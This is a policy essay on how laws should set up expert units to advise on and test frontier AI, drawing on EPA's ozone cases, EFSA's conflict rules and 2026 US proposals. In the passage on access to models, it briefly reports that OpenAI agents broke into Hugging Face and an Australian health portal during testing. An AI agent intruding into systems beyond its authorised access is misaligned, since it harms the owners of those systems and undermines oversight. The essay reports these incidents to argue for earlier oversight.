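The evidence that ozone causes harm was strong at 0.08 ppm and weaker below it. Some of the most direct evidence came from two studies by William Adams, each of which had 30 healthy volunteers breathe air with measured amounts of ozone. He tested 0.08 and 0.06 ppm but nothing in between. At 0.06 ppm, at most six volunteers lost a tenth or more of their lung function, a loss that EPA considered harmful for people with asthma.

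CASAC's scientists disagreed about these results. One called the number of data points "pitiful", and another thought the changes might be normal variation. Adams found no statistically significant average effect at 0.06 ppm. EPA reanalysed his data and found one, but decided the study was too small to support firm conclusions about the whole population.

EPA also had more than 250 studies that compared ozone levels with illness in large populations. Some found a link at levels well below 0.075 ppm. But EPA doubted that it could separate the effect of ozone at such low levels from that of other pollutants in the same air.

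In March 2008 EPA set the ozone limit at 0.075 ppm, above the range CASAC had recommended. It explained that a lower limit would do much more good only if the harm continued at levels well below those in the main laboratory studies, and if ozone caused the illness that the population studies had found at those levels. EPA was "not prepared to make these assumptions". It also described CASAC's recommendation as a mixture of science and policy.

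#### The first lawsuit

Mississippi and several industry groups sued because they thought the limit too strict, while other states, New York City, and health and environmental groups sued because they thought it too lax. The court then paused the cases because EPA, under President Obama's appointee Lisa Jackson, wanted to reconsider the limit. The agency proposed a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm, but the White House rejected it, as the law firm Troutman recounts in *D.C. Circuit Defers to EPA Judgment on Ozone Standard* (2013). EPA dropped the reconsideration in September 2011.

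The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the limit of 0.075 ppm in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* in July 2013. The judges refused to choose between experts and asked only whether EPA had given a rational explanation.

The health groups' most interesting argument was that EPA hadn't properly explained why it departed from CASAC's advice. The judges answered with a distinction between two kinds of disagreement:

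- If EPA rejects a scientific finding, it must give a sound scientific reason, and the court will check whether the evidence supports it.
- If EPA accepts the science but makes a different policy choice, the court checks only that the choice isn't arbitrary.

The court treated the dispute as one about policy and deferred to EPA. It did so because CASAC had never made clear whether its ceiling of 0.070 ppm rested on a finding of harm at that level or on a judgment about how large the margin of safety should be, and because CASAC had admitted that scientists were uncertain which level would fully protect health. If CASAC had concluded that harm was likely at 0.070 ppm, EPA's general remarks about uncertainty wouldn't have been enough.

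The law professor Richard Lazarus (2013) noted that Jackson herself had called the 2008 limit too weak, which means the court upheld a limit that both the head of EPA and its science committee had criticised. The result was hard on CASAC, but the distinction between kinds of claim is sensible, and a committee that wants a full answer has to say which kind it is making.

The same problem could easily arise with AI. In the worked example above, a committee might recommend only that a model should raise attackers' chances of success by no more than a fifth. A council could then allow an increase of half and call this a different view of acceptable risk. The committee would do better to report separately that it expects 0.005 successful attacks a year without the model, and that a tolerance of 0.001 extra attacks a year implies a limit of a fifth. To allow an increase of half, the council would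 then have to argue that the expected number without the model was 0.002 or lower, or admit that it would tolerate 0.0025 extra attacks a year.

#### The 2015 limit

In the next review, CASAC separated its scientific advice from its policy advice. It again recommended a range of 0.060 to 0.070 ppm based on the scientific evidence, and said that choosing a level within that range was a policy judgment. Its policy advice was to set the standard below 0.070 ppm, because there was "substantial scientific certainty" of several harmful effects at that level.

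EPA received about 430,000 written comments and in October 2015 lowered the limit to 0.070 ppm, the top of CASAC's range. It relied partly on new laboratory studies. It also estimated that, in a set of cities, between 96% and more than 99% of children would avoid repeated exposure to ozone at 0.060 ppm or above while active enough for it to affect them. Health and environmental groups pointed to data suggesting that 18,000 children would still have repeated exposures at 0.070 ppm or above in the worst year and place.

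The D.C. Circuit upheld this limit too, in *Murray Energy Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019). EPA had stayed within the scientific range, and CASAC itself had labelled its advice to go lower as policy. That clear label made the advice easier for EPA to reject, although CASAC's vagueness had hurt it in the first case. The device should probably work this way, but committees lose some influence when they label their advice honestly.

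### What the duty to give reasons changed

Because of this duty, anyone can read in detail what CASAC recommended in 2006, which studies it relied on, why EPA doubted them and which assumptions EPA refused to make. Without it, EPA could have published the figure of 0.075 with a few general sentences about balance.

The duty also exposed some bad explanations, mostly for the secondary limit. CASAC wanted a measure of the ozone that plants absorb over a growing season, because that matters more for plants than one afternoon of high ozone. In 2008 EPA agreed about the biology but made the secondary limit identical to the primary one. It defended this by comparing the limit with a seasonal level of 21 units, although CASAC had recommended between 7 and 15. EPA never explained why 21 would protect plants well enough, and in 2013 the court told it to explain or reconsider.

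EPA made the two limits identical again in 2015, aiming to keep the average of three growing seasons at or below 17 units. CASAC had warned that an average can hide one very damaging year. Seasons of 10, 17 and 24 units, for example, average 17. CASAC had also advised EPA to choose a lower level if it used an average. In 2019 the court found that EPA hadn't justified the averaging and sent the limit back a second time.

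These victories did little to protect the plants in the meantime. In 2013 the judges left the inadequate secondary limit in force because removing it would have taken away the existing protection. EPA then took up the court's instruction in its next regular review, but eleven years after the 2008 rule it still had not given an adequate explanation.

It's also doubtful that the duty to answer lowered the primary limit. CASAC gave much the same advice before 2008, when EPA rejected it, and before 2015, when EPA adopted the top of its recommended range. Between those decisions, the evidence improved and a different administration took office. In 2011 the White House blocked a lower limit that both CASAC and the head of EPA supported.

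That last episode exposed another gap in the duty to answer, which applies only when EPA proposes or adopts a limit. Several groups challenged EPA's decision to abandon its reconsideration, but the court said it had no jurisdiction because dropping a proposal wasn't a final action. The duty didn't apply in 2023 either, when most of CASAC recommended a primary limit between 0.055 and 0.060 ppm and EPA responded by starting a new review. An AI law should therefore require the council to answer by a fixed date, even if it decides to leave the threshold unchanged.

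### How the form fails

#### Choosing and dismissing the experts

A decision-maker who chooses the committee can avoid having to reject its advice. In October 2018, for example, EPA's acting head, Andrew Wheeler, dismissed the panel of about 20 specialists helping CASAC review the limits for fine particles, or soot. The Clean Air Act requires the seven-member committee but not the larger panels, so he could do this. The committee told him in 2019 that it lacked some of the expertise it needed and asked him to bring the panel back or appoint a similar one. He gave it a pool of consultants instead.

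The dismissed specialists met on their own and recommended lowering the yearly soot limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. Most members of the official committee, CASAC, thought the existing limit could stay, and EPA kept it in 2020. The specialists were now private citizens, so EPA had no legal duty to answer them as it had to answer CASAC.

The next administration also used its power over the membership. In 2021 EPA's new head, Michael Regan, dismissed everyone on CASAC and appointed a new committee. Most of the new members wanted a limit between 8 and 10, and EPA chose 9 in 2024. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed that committee, and in November EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the limit of 9.

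Both parties could say they were repairing a committee their opponents had distorted, and both may have believed it. Either way, replacing the members weakened EPA's duty to give reasons, which means little when EPA has just picked the committee it must answer. Fixed, staggered terms would make it harder to remake a committee this way, especially if members could lose their seats only for misconduct or neglect and someone other than the decision-maker made some of the appointments.

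In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the reactor committee's staff and functions to the minimum its statute required, and to concentrate its reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. An order can't repeal a statute, so Congress's requirement that the committee "shall review each application" protected its main job, but anything it did only by custom was easy to cut.

A legislature can repeal the statute that protects a committee. In October 2025, Britain's Conservative Party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if it returned to power, which would end the carbon budgets and ministers' duty to answer the Climate Change Committee.

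#### Late reviews

EPA's reviews often miss their legal deadline. EPA did not begin the review that led to the 2008 ozone limit until 2000, three years after setting the previous limit, and finished it only under a timetable agreed in court. The 2008 limit came 11 years after the previous one, and the next took more than seven years. Lawsuits prolonged the dispute over the 2008 limit by five years and the dispute over the next one by almost four.

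The duty to give reasons probably adds to the delay, since officials write more carefully when they expect judges to read every line. That delay may be acceptable for an air-quality limit that will last a decade, but a five-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI even if every review finished on time.

#### Depending on the agency's staff

EPA staff first summarise the science and then set out the policy options, and CASAC reviews both documents, as the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards* describes. This lets busy professors on the committee cover a large body of research, but officials who work for the decision-maker choose much of the starting material.

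The ozone cases contain two small examples. In 2008, EPA used a seasonal level of 21 units, the top of its staff's range, which went higher than CASAC's. In the next review, CASAC complained that the staff's analysis gave too much weight to a study of cottonwood trees, which are unusually sensitive to ozone, but it based its own recommendation on staff estimates that still included them. EPA removed the cottonwood data, which made the same level of ozone look less harmful to trees, and the court accepted this because CASAC's advice had been inconsistent.

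A committee with a few analysts of its own could have redone the calculation before giving its advice. The Climate Change Committee can hire its own staff. The reactor committee's law lets it choose engineers or scientists, by its own criteria, to serve as fellows for two years. An AI committee would need such staff more than either, because it would otherwise depend on the developer or the deciding council for every test result.

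### Which AI laws contain the device

California has twice come close to creating such a committee. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models that would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, with the state Senate's approval, and legislative leaders the other four. Each year a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds that determined which models the law covered, and each update would have needed the board's approval to take effect.

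This would have given the board more than an advisory role. The agency wouldn't have had to answer the board's objections, because it couldn't have acted without the board's consent. The board would have shared the final decision, including how much risk to accept, and a deadlock would have left the old threshold in place. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost without regard to how risky their uses were, so the veto is little evidence for or against the board.

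The state's next law, SB 53, passed in 2025. A California Assembly analysis called it narrower than its predecessor, with a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. SB 53 has no board. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

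Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend any changes. It has to consider:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and match a federal definition where that fits the purposes of SB 53
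- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them
- whether the definitions are simple to apply
- whether outsiders can check who is covered.

The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a deadline every year after that. In August 2026, it listed no filed reports.

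These criteria should produce clear definitions, but none of them concerns how dangerous a model is at a given level. The department must also keep the definition of a frontier model current with the frontier of AI development. It could do that by raising the compute threshold as models grow, even if the models just below the new threshold were more dangerous than ever. However, the law requires the department to consider recent evidence and the scientific literature, so it could choose to study how dangerous models are at a given level.

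SB 53 sets a deadline for the advice, but the section on the review doesn't require anyone to answer it. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, as the California Assembly recorded. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that any update now needs a vote of the Legislature. If the Legislature does nothing, the old definitions stay and nobody has to explain why. The advice also comes from a government department rather than an independent committee.

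It would be hard to make a whole legislature give reasons, because its members vote for different reasons. One way round this is Britain's process for carbon budgets, in which the minister makes a proposal and explains any departure from the advice before Parliament votes. California could likewise have the governor or the Attorney General reply to the Department of Technology within, say, 60 days, and leave the vote to the Legislature.

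*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. That similarity doesn't establish that either state copied the yearly review of definitions. When New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced a new office in the Department of Financial Services that would assess large developers and report every year. Its report would be a natural place to recommend a new threshold, but the device also requires the law to name someone who must reply.

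The EU comes closer than California to requiring an answer to advice, because its AI Office must deal with a qualified alert by a deadline, though it need not explain the result.

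## Writing the mandate and the rules of accountability

Whoever drafts the law or order behind a technical unit has to choose its form and then write the clauses that govern it. On the record of the bodies already described, the three forms compare like this:

| | Expert panel | Standing unit | Statutory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | Part-time, with no fixed minimum in the EU | Full-time | Part-time, sometimes with a small staff |
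| Access to models | Through the deciding council, if at all | Direct, but usually voluntary | Whatever the law makes others hand over |
| Speed | Weeks to months | Weeks, once it has the model | Months to years |
| Protection from dismissal | Fixed terms of two or three years | None without a statute | Strong for the committee, often weak for its members |
| Breadth | 40 to 60 people from many fields | Whoever it can hire | 7 to 15 members in the US cases, plus specialists |
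| Cost | Some fees and travel | From $10 million a year (US) to over $80 million (UK) | Daily fees and a small staff |

### Choosing and combining the forms

A panel suits a government that needs advice across many fields but doesn't need to run its own tests. This may be true of a small country choosing its first thresholds, since it can often use test results from abroad. A standing unit is worth its much higher cost when decisions depend on what a particular model can do. A statutory committee makes sense when the same decision recurs and the council making it has reasons to ignore unwelcome advice.

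A government that both sets thresholds and applies them to models probably needs to combine permanent staff with outside experts. One law could create a standing unit to run the tests and a committee of about a dozen outsiders to review the results and sign the formal advice. The committee could keep a list of specialists, such as virologists, to call in for a few weeks when needed. The council would then have to answer the committee, and a minister couldn't simply move the committee's members to other jobs.

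The main drawback is delay. If the committee took two weeks of a 30-day review, the testers would lose almost half their time. For individual models, two or three committee members should therefore be able to sign within a few days. The full committee can spend longer on the thresholds.

On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced plans for a regulator to enforce safety standards on frontier AI companies. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the country's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. This would avoid the gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute found in Britain, where the testers have no regulator to turn to. The announcement did not set the thresholds, so there is still time to require the regulator to respond to the AI Safety Institute's advice.

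### The questions the unit may study

A mandate can list the harms that the unit may study or let it study any serious harm from AI. OpenAI took the narrow approach in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which would make the US testing centre (CAISSI, then called CAISI) the main evaluator of advanced models. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision and found that its use of "safety" covers only catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. She considered this limit defensible because these risks could end in catastrophe, and added that a short list is in principle easier to administer. But there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and the list leaves out fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

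Leaving those out has a political downside. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. A reasonable compromise is to require the unit to test models for a short list of harms and allow it to study a wider list.

The most common flaw in a mandate is an undefined key term. Khan points out that the blueprint's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint doesn't define. A developer could then argue that any awkward test falls outside the unit's remit. A definition with numbers, such as harm that could kill 50 people or cost $1 billion, would end most of these arguments.

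The clause should also leave the council to decide how much risk is tolerable. The unit can report the consequences of tolerating several levels of risk, as in the worked example above, without recommending one.

### The right to act unasked

Some units are allowed to study only what the council asks about. Others, such as the food safety authority EFSA and the EU's AI panel, can start work on their own initiative. An AI unit needs this right, because the council may not know about a new danger or may prefer not to hear about it.

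The right to start work unasked is of little use without time and money. Members of the EU panel who draft an alert unasked get only their travel expenses, and a standing unit can have no time to use the right if the council's requests fill every working day. The mandate can prevent this by reserving part of the budget for work the unit chooses itself. If a fifth is reserved, a unit of 40 people would have the equivalent of eight doing such work. Fixing the share also reassures the council that the other 32 will work on its requests.

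### The American proposals of 2026

The clauses on access and funding are the hardest to agree on. A long US debate over both in 2026 produced three main proposals.

#### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body for advanced AI. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so his company would be among those the body tested. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

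The new body would work as follows:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that meets them counts as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open.
2. Developers voluntarily submit such models for up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Government agencies and national laboratories help with national security.
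4. Once the tests have proved effective, they become compulsory, and a model has to pass before its developer can release it in the US.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the watchdog's board. He would have its tests updated about every quarter at first. Developers would help design them in the beginning, but the watchdog would later write its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

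In its compulsory form, this body would write the thresholds, run the tests and in effect decide which models reach the market. That would make it both a technical unit and a deciding council, a combination that critics of Executive Order 14409 object to in the role of the NSA's director.

The idea quickly attracted supporters. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical argument for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory.

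#### The industry's own plan, SAFA

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

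The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. OpenAI has publicly confirmed the joint work, but the name, the timetable and the lack of oversight come from unnamed sources. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web had not independently verified these details.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to 李's Chinese account of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a draft White House order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

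SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its founders hadn't decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISSI. Stan found no description of any enforcement powers. If it has none, a company could leave as soon as a finding would cost it money.

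#### The draft Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would give the US centre a basis in law and let it certify private auditors, called independent verification organizations. Frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain one of these auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

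The auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether its precautions are adequate against catastrophic risks. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls this the draft's best section but notes that the text doesn't force a company to follow an auditor's recommendations.

The draft includes two safeguards against the risk that a federal body might become weak or passive. State attorneys general could obtain the non-public audit information and would share enforcement with the federal government, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The centre would also have $100 million a year, about ten times its present allocation, according to AI Brief's *Bipartisan House draft lays out a broad federal AI rulebook* (2026), which cites FedScoop.

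DLA Piper's *US Federal* reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the GAAIA discussion draft within hours of its release. Many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or in the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

### Access to models

A unit can get models in three ways:

- **By voluntary agreement.** This is quick to arrange, and both AISI and CAISSI work this way. But the company decides what to show, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.
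- **By long-term contract.** Nguyen and colleagues would put several years of funding and several years of access into one agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include systems that the company uses only internally.
- **By law.** The developer has to give access if it wants to sell the model. Australia's plan would require companies to allow independent evaluation.

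A law is the safest basis for the unit's mandate if the country's market is large enough to matter to AI companies. A contract is a decent substitute while legislators are still debating the law.

Access often begins too late. Hassabis's 30 days of access come just before release, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during the company's own tests. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and the company told the government only in September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. A unit whose mandate covered only releases would have had no role in either case. The mandate should therefore cover unreleased models above a compute threshold and require developers to report incidents within days.

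The deadline for evaluations also needs careful drafting. OpenAI's blueprint would require an evaluation by the US centre before release, but the centre couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the rule would bind developers only as far as the centre's staff could keep up with the evaluations.

Suppose a unit has three teams, and each needs 30 days to test a model. The unit can test about 36 models a year, but if the roughly five leading US companies that Khan counts all submit a model in the same month, two won't be tested by the deadline. Without a deadline, though, an underfunded unit could hold up every release in the country. It would be fairer to both sides to allow a single short extension and then publish a list of the tests that the unit didn't finish, so that the council would know which results were missing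 when it approved a model.

### Funding

Critics of industry funding sometimes underrate the case for it. Testing takes a lot of computing power and people whom AI companies would also like to hire. Hassabis argues that only substantial funding, mostly from industry, can pay for both. CAISSI's funding of $10 million a year supports his point, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt whether the centre has the money and expertise to examine the newest models. It is also fair, to some extent, to make the companies that create a risk pay to have it checked. Kahn adds that the Trump administration doesn't want a licensing agency and can more easily accept a body that costs taxpayers nothing.

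The case against this arrangement draws on experience elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA's record is mixed. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, said that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA later gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 that deserved the label. The complaints about FINRA concern weak enforcement rather than faulty measurement, so they apply more to a body that can keep models off the market than to one that only tests them.

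Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers mostly don't. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most small companies until they build a frontier model.

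#### Separating specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues would let industry pay for some of the work but not all of it. They divide it into three parts:

| Part | What it covers | Who pays or does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Defining "safe" and "tested" | Only neutral money from outside the industry |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software and equipment | Industry, through an engineering body such as MLCommons |
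| Evaluation | Testing the models | Public-interest institutions, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology |

This keeps company money away from the definitions, where it could do the most harm. A developer that helps define "safe" can influence every later result without interfering in any test. SAFA would do the opposite, since three developers would found the body that sets the standards.

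The plan has two weak points. First, someone has to decide how many attempts the testing software gives a model and how much computation it allows. AISI found that the limit on computation changes an agent's measured ability, so companies that built the only testing software could still affect the results. Evaluators should have the right to inspect and change that software. Second, Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would provide the neutral funding. In practice it would come from governments or foundations, and the US centre's small budget shows how little a government may choose to give.

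#### A levy

How easily a company can stop paying probably matters more than whether the money comes from industry. A legislature can set a compulsory levy, collect it through the treasury and fix the unit's budget for several years, so that no company can cut its payment after a bad result. Large financial companies pay for the Office of Financial Research in much the same way. If the companies covered had $100 billion in combined revenue, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, the sum reported for the draft Act.

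Nguyen and colleagues would probably still object to funding specifications with a levy, because they want no money from AI companies to influence the specifications. Funding testing with a levy and specifications with general taxation would satisfy them and cost the taxpayer fairly little, since writing specifications takes far less computing power than testing models.

The draft Act has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If a developer picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer. A licence from the centre helps, because the auditor could lose it. Letting the centre assign the auditor while the developer pays would help more.

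### Appointment and removal

A director can serve at a minister's pleasure or for a fixed term with some protection from removal. The first option is common, and it lets the minister easily replace a director who is incompetent or merely inconvenient. CAISSI's Collin Burns lasted four days. The Office of Financial Research, whose director is confirmed by the Senate for a six-year term, is a better model. The mandate should also limit the grounds for removal to misconduct, incapacity or serious neglect, and require published reasons.

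Leaving the director's post vacant can weaken a unit as much as dismissing the director. Acting directors have run both CAISSI and the Office of Financial Research, and an acting director who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to please the people who will make the appointment. A good clause sets a deadline for the nomination and, if the deadline is missed, has someone other than the council choose the acting director.

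The mass dismissals from the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee showed that committee members need the same protection, along with staggered terms and more than one appointing body. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members. But Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire interests of their own. The value of an independent majority therefore depends on how the rules define independence.

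### Conflicts of interest

#### What happened at EFSA

EFSA has faced disputes over its independence for most of its history, and 2012 was its worst year. In May the European Parliament delayed its approval of the authority's accounts, partly over conflicts of interest. That month the chair of EFSA's management board resigned to join the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body that food companies help fund. In October the European Court of Auditors reported that none of the four EU agencies it examined, including EFSA, managed conflicts of interest adequately.

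EFSA tightened its rules in stages. The 2017 version, which is the best known, has two main limits:

- An expert can't join a panel within two years of working for, or advising, a company with an interest in that panel's subject.
- Private money can make up at most 25% of the research budget that an expert manages.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported that almost 60% of EFSA's experts had ties to industry in 2013 and 46% in 2017, shortly before the new policy. The group defines ties broadly, so these figures are better evidence of the trend than of the level. It criticised the new policy because the two-year rule covers only companies relevant to the expert's own panel, not everything EFSA regulates.

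Strict independence rules can also make experts harder to recruit. When the EU amended EFSA's founding law in 2019, legislators noted that fewer people were applying to join the panels. The rules were probably only part of the reason, since panel work is also time-consuming and modestly paid. The legislators kept the rules and asked member states to help find more candidates. EFSA can also invite people with conflicts as "hearing experts", who answer a panel's questions but don't draft its opinion or vote on it.

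#### Applying the rules to AI

Excluding experts is a greater loss in AI because the pool is smaller. A toxicologist can spend a whole career in universities and public institutes, but many specialists in advanced models have worked for, or taken money from, the companies that build them. Nguyen and colleagues note that this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Several generations of models are released in two years, so EFSA's two-year rule would exclude many of the people who know the current models best.

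The names reported for SAFA show how small the pool is. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises the US centre. He may be an excellent choice on technical grounds. But he would have ties to a developer, a government tester and an industry standards body at the same time. (Some of the people on the list had not yet heard from the companies.)

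Having no clear rule is also risky. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced Burns because he had once worked for Anthropic. A written rule with a fixed period would have settled in advance whether that job disqualified him and made it harder to use his past as a pretext for replacing him.

A mandate doesn't have to choose between banning people and ignoring their ties. It can vary the rule with the task:

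| Tie to a developer | Running tests | Signing findings or voting | Giving evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job, contract or shares | No | No | Yes |
| Job or contract that ended within two years | Yes, but not on that developer's models | No | Yes |
| Research grant, up to 25% of the expert's budget | Yes, but not on that developer's models | Yes, but not on that developer's models | Yes |
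| Older tie, with no shares left | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everyone would declare their ties publicly. Shares belong in the first row because someone who left a laboratory five years ago may still own stock worth more than a year's salary. The table doesn't fully cover rivalry, since a former OpenAI employee could in theory be too hard on Anthropic. Putting two testers with different backgrounds on each team would reduce that problem.

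Nguyen and colleagues suggest making evaluation a profession as a longer-term remedy. Their proposal includes stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop people from treating a testing job as a step towards one at a laboratory. Producing enough evaluators would take years, but the unit would then depend less on the companies' former staff.

#### The EU's requirements for outside evaluators

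The EU faces the same problem with the outside organisations that evaluate models for developers under the AI Act. In June 2026 the AI Office asked for experts to discuss the qualifications and independence it should expect of these evaluators (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). It selected 20 organisations, and 19 attended the online workshop on 15 July.

The AI Office published its account in October, in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It had proposed a system that scores evaluators on two things:

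- **Qualification:** they should know the subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, and have the skills to evaluate models.
- **Independence:** the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them.

The participants broadly liked the proposal. They asked for clarification of the scoring and suggested criteria for judging financial and managerial independence. The AI Office responded to their concerns but described its position as provisional, because the field is still developing.

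Scores suit a small field better than pass or fail, since they show which evaluator is the best available. They shouldn't be averaged, though, because an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for skill and 2 for independence would get 5.5, the same as one with 5 and 6. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent skill from making up for a lack of independence.

Other fields already have some independence rules that could be used here. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, notes that under the EU's Digital Services Act, an auditor's independence depends partly on the services it sold to the same company in the previous 12 months. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 defines independence for auditors of US companies' accounts. A 12-month rule would be less strict for AI evaluators than EFSA's two-year period, and is probably a sensible starting point for organisations that only run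 tests.

### Publication and the council's answer

The unit can publish everything, publish nothing or divide its findings into levels. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the levels defined before the unit makes its first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

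When a unit fails to publish its assessments, the usual cause is an order from above, like the one that stopped CAISSI. The mandate can make such an order harder to give by requiring each report to come out automatically on a fixed date unless the director signs a public notice giving the reason for the delay and its end date.

Developers shouldn't decide alone what to redact from their safety reports. Under OpenAI's blueprint, they would write the reports themselves and redact whatever they considered a security risk or a trade secret. The yearly audit would check whether they had followed their own framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan would have them file the full version confidentially with a regulator and would appoint someone to settle disputes over redactions.

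AISI advises evaluators to describe each test separately, including how they tried to bring out the model's full ability. It also advises them to estimate the uncertainty and write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. The unit should also publish its funding and its members' interests to avoid the criticism that the UN panel received.

The council, in turn, has a duty to give reasons. The clause should set a fixed date for its reply, which the ozone cases show is needed, and require the council to state whether it disputes the evidence or accepts it but makes a different choice.

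### Outside review of the unit's own work

A technical unit can make mistakes, and others may notice them before its staff do. Review can mean outside comments on a single report, a periodic inspection of the whole unit or having someone else repeat its tests. A unit that handles dangerous models also needs security inspections, as the incident at AISI showed.

The choice of reviewer causes the most trouble. Under its original law, EFSA commissioned its own outside evaluation every six years, in collaboration with the European Commission. The 2019 amendment made the Commission responsible for the evaluation and required it every five years. EFSA no longer has a say in choosing its reviewer, but the Commission now reviews a body whose advice it sometimes finds inconvenient. A parliament's audit office would be a better reviewer than either the Commission or an evaluator commissioned by the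 agency itself.

Reviewers would also learn more from checking old findings than from counting reports and staff, which they tend to do because it is easy. If the unit reported that a model couldn't do something and users got it to do that within six months, reviewers should find out why. Repeating one or two evaluations a year in another country's laboratory would catch other mistakes. AISI and the US centre have already worked together on a Chinese model.

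Public comment matters most when a unit's tests become binding. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, usually a developer. US law requires agencies to consult the public and give reasons when they change binding rules. A unit that updated its tests every quarter couldn't hold a full consultation each time. It could consult once a year on its methods and then change individual tests within those methods, which would also keep the test questions secret.

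### A model mandate

The numbers below are starting points for a legislature to adjust. A company could adopt most of these clauses for an internal unit, with its board replacing the legislature and an outside trustee making some of the appointments.

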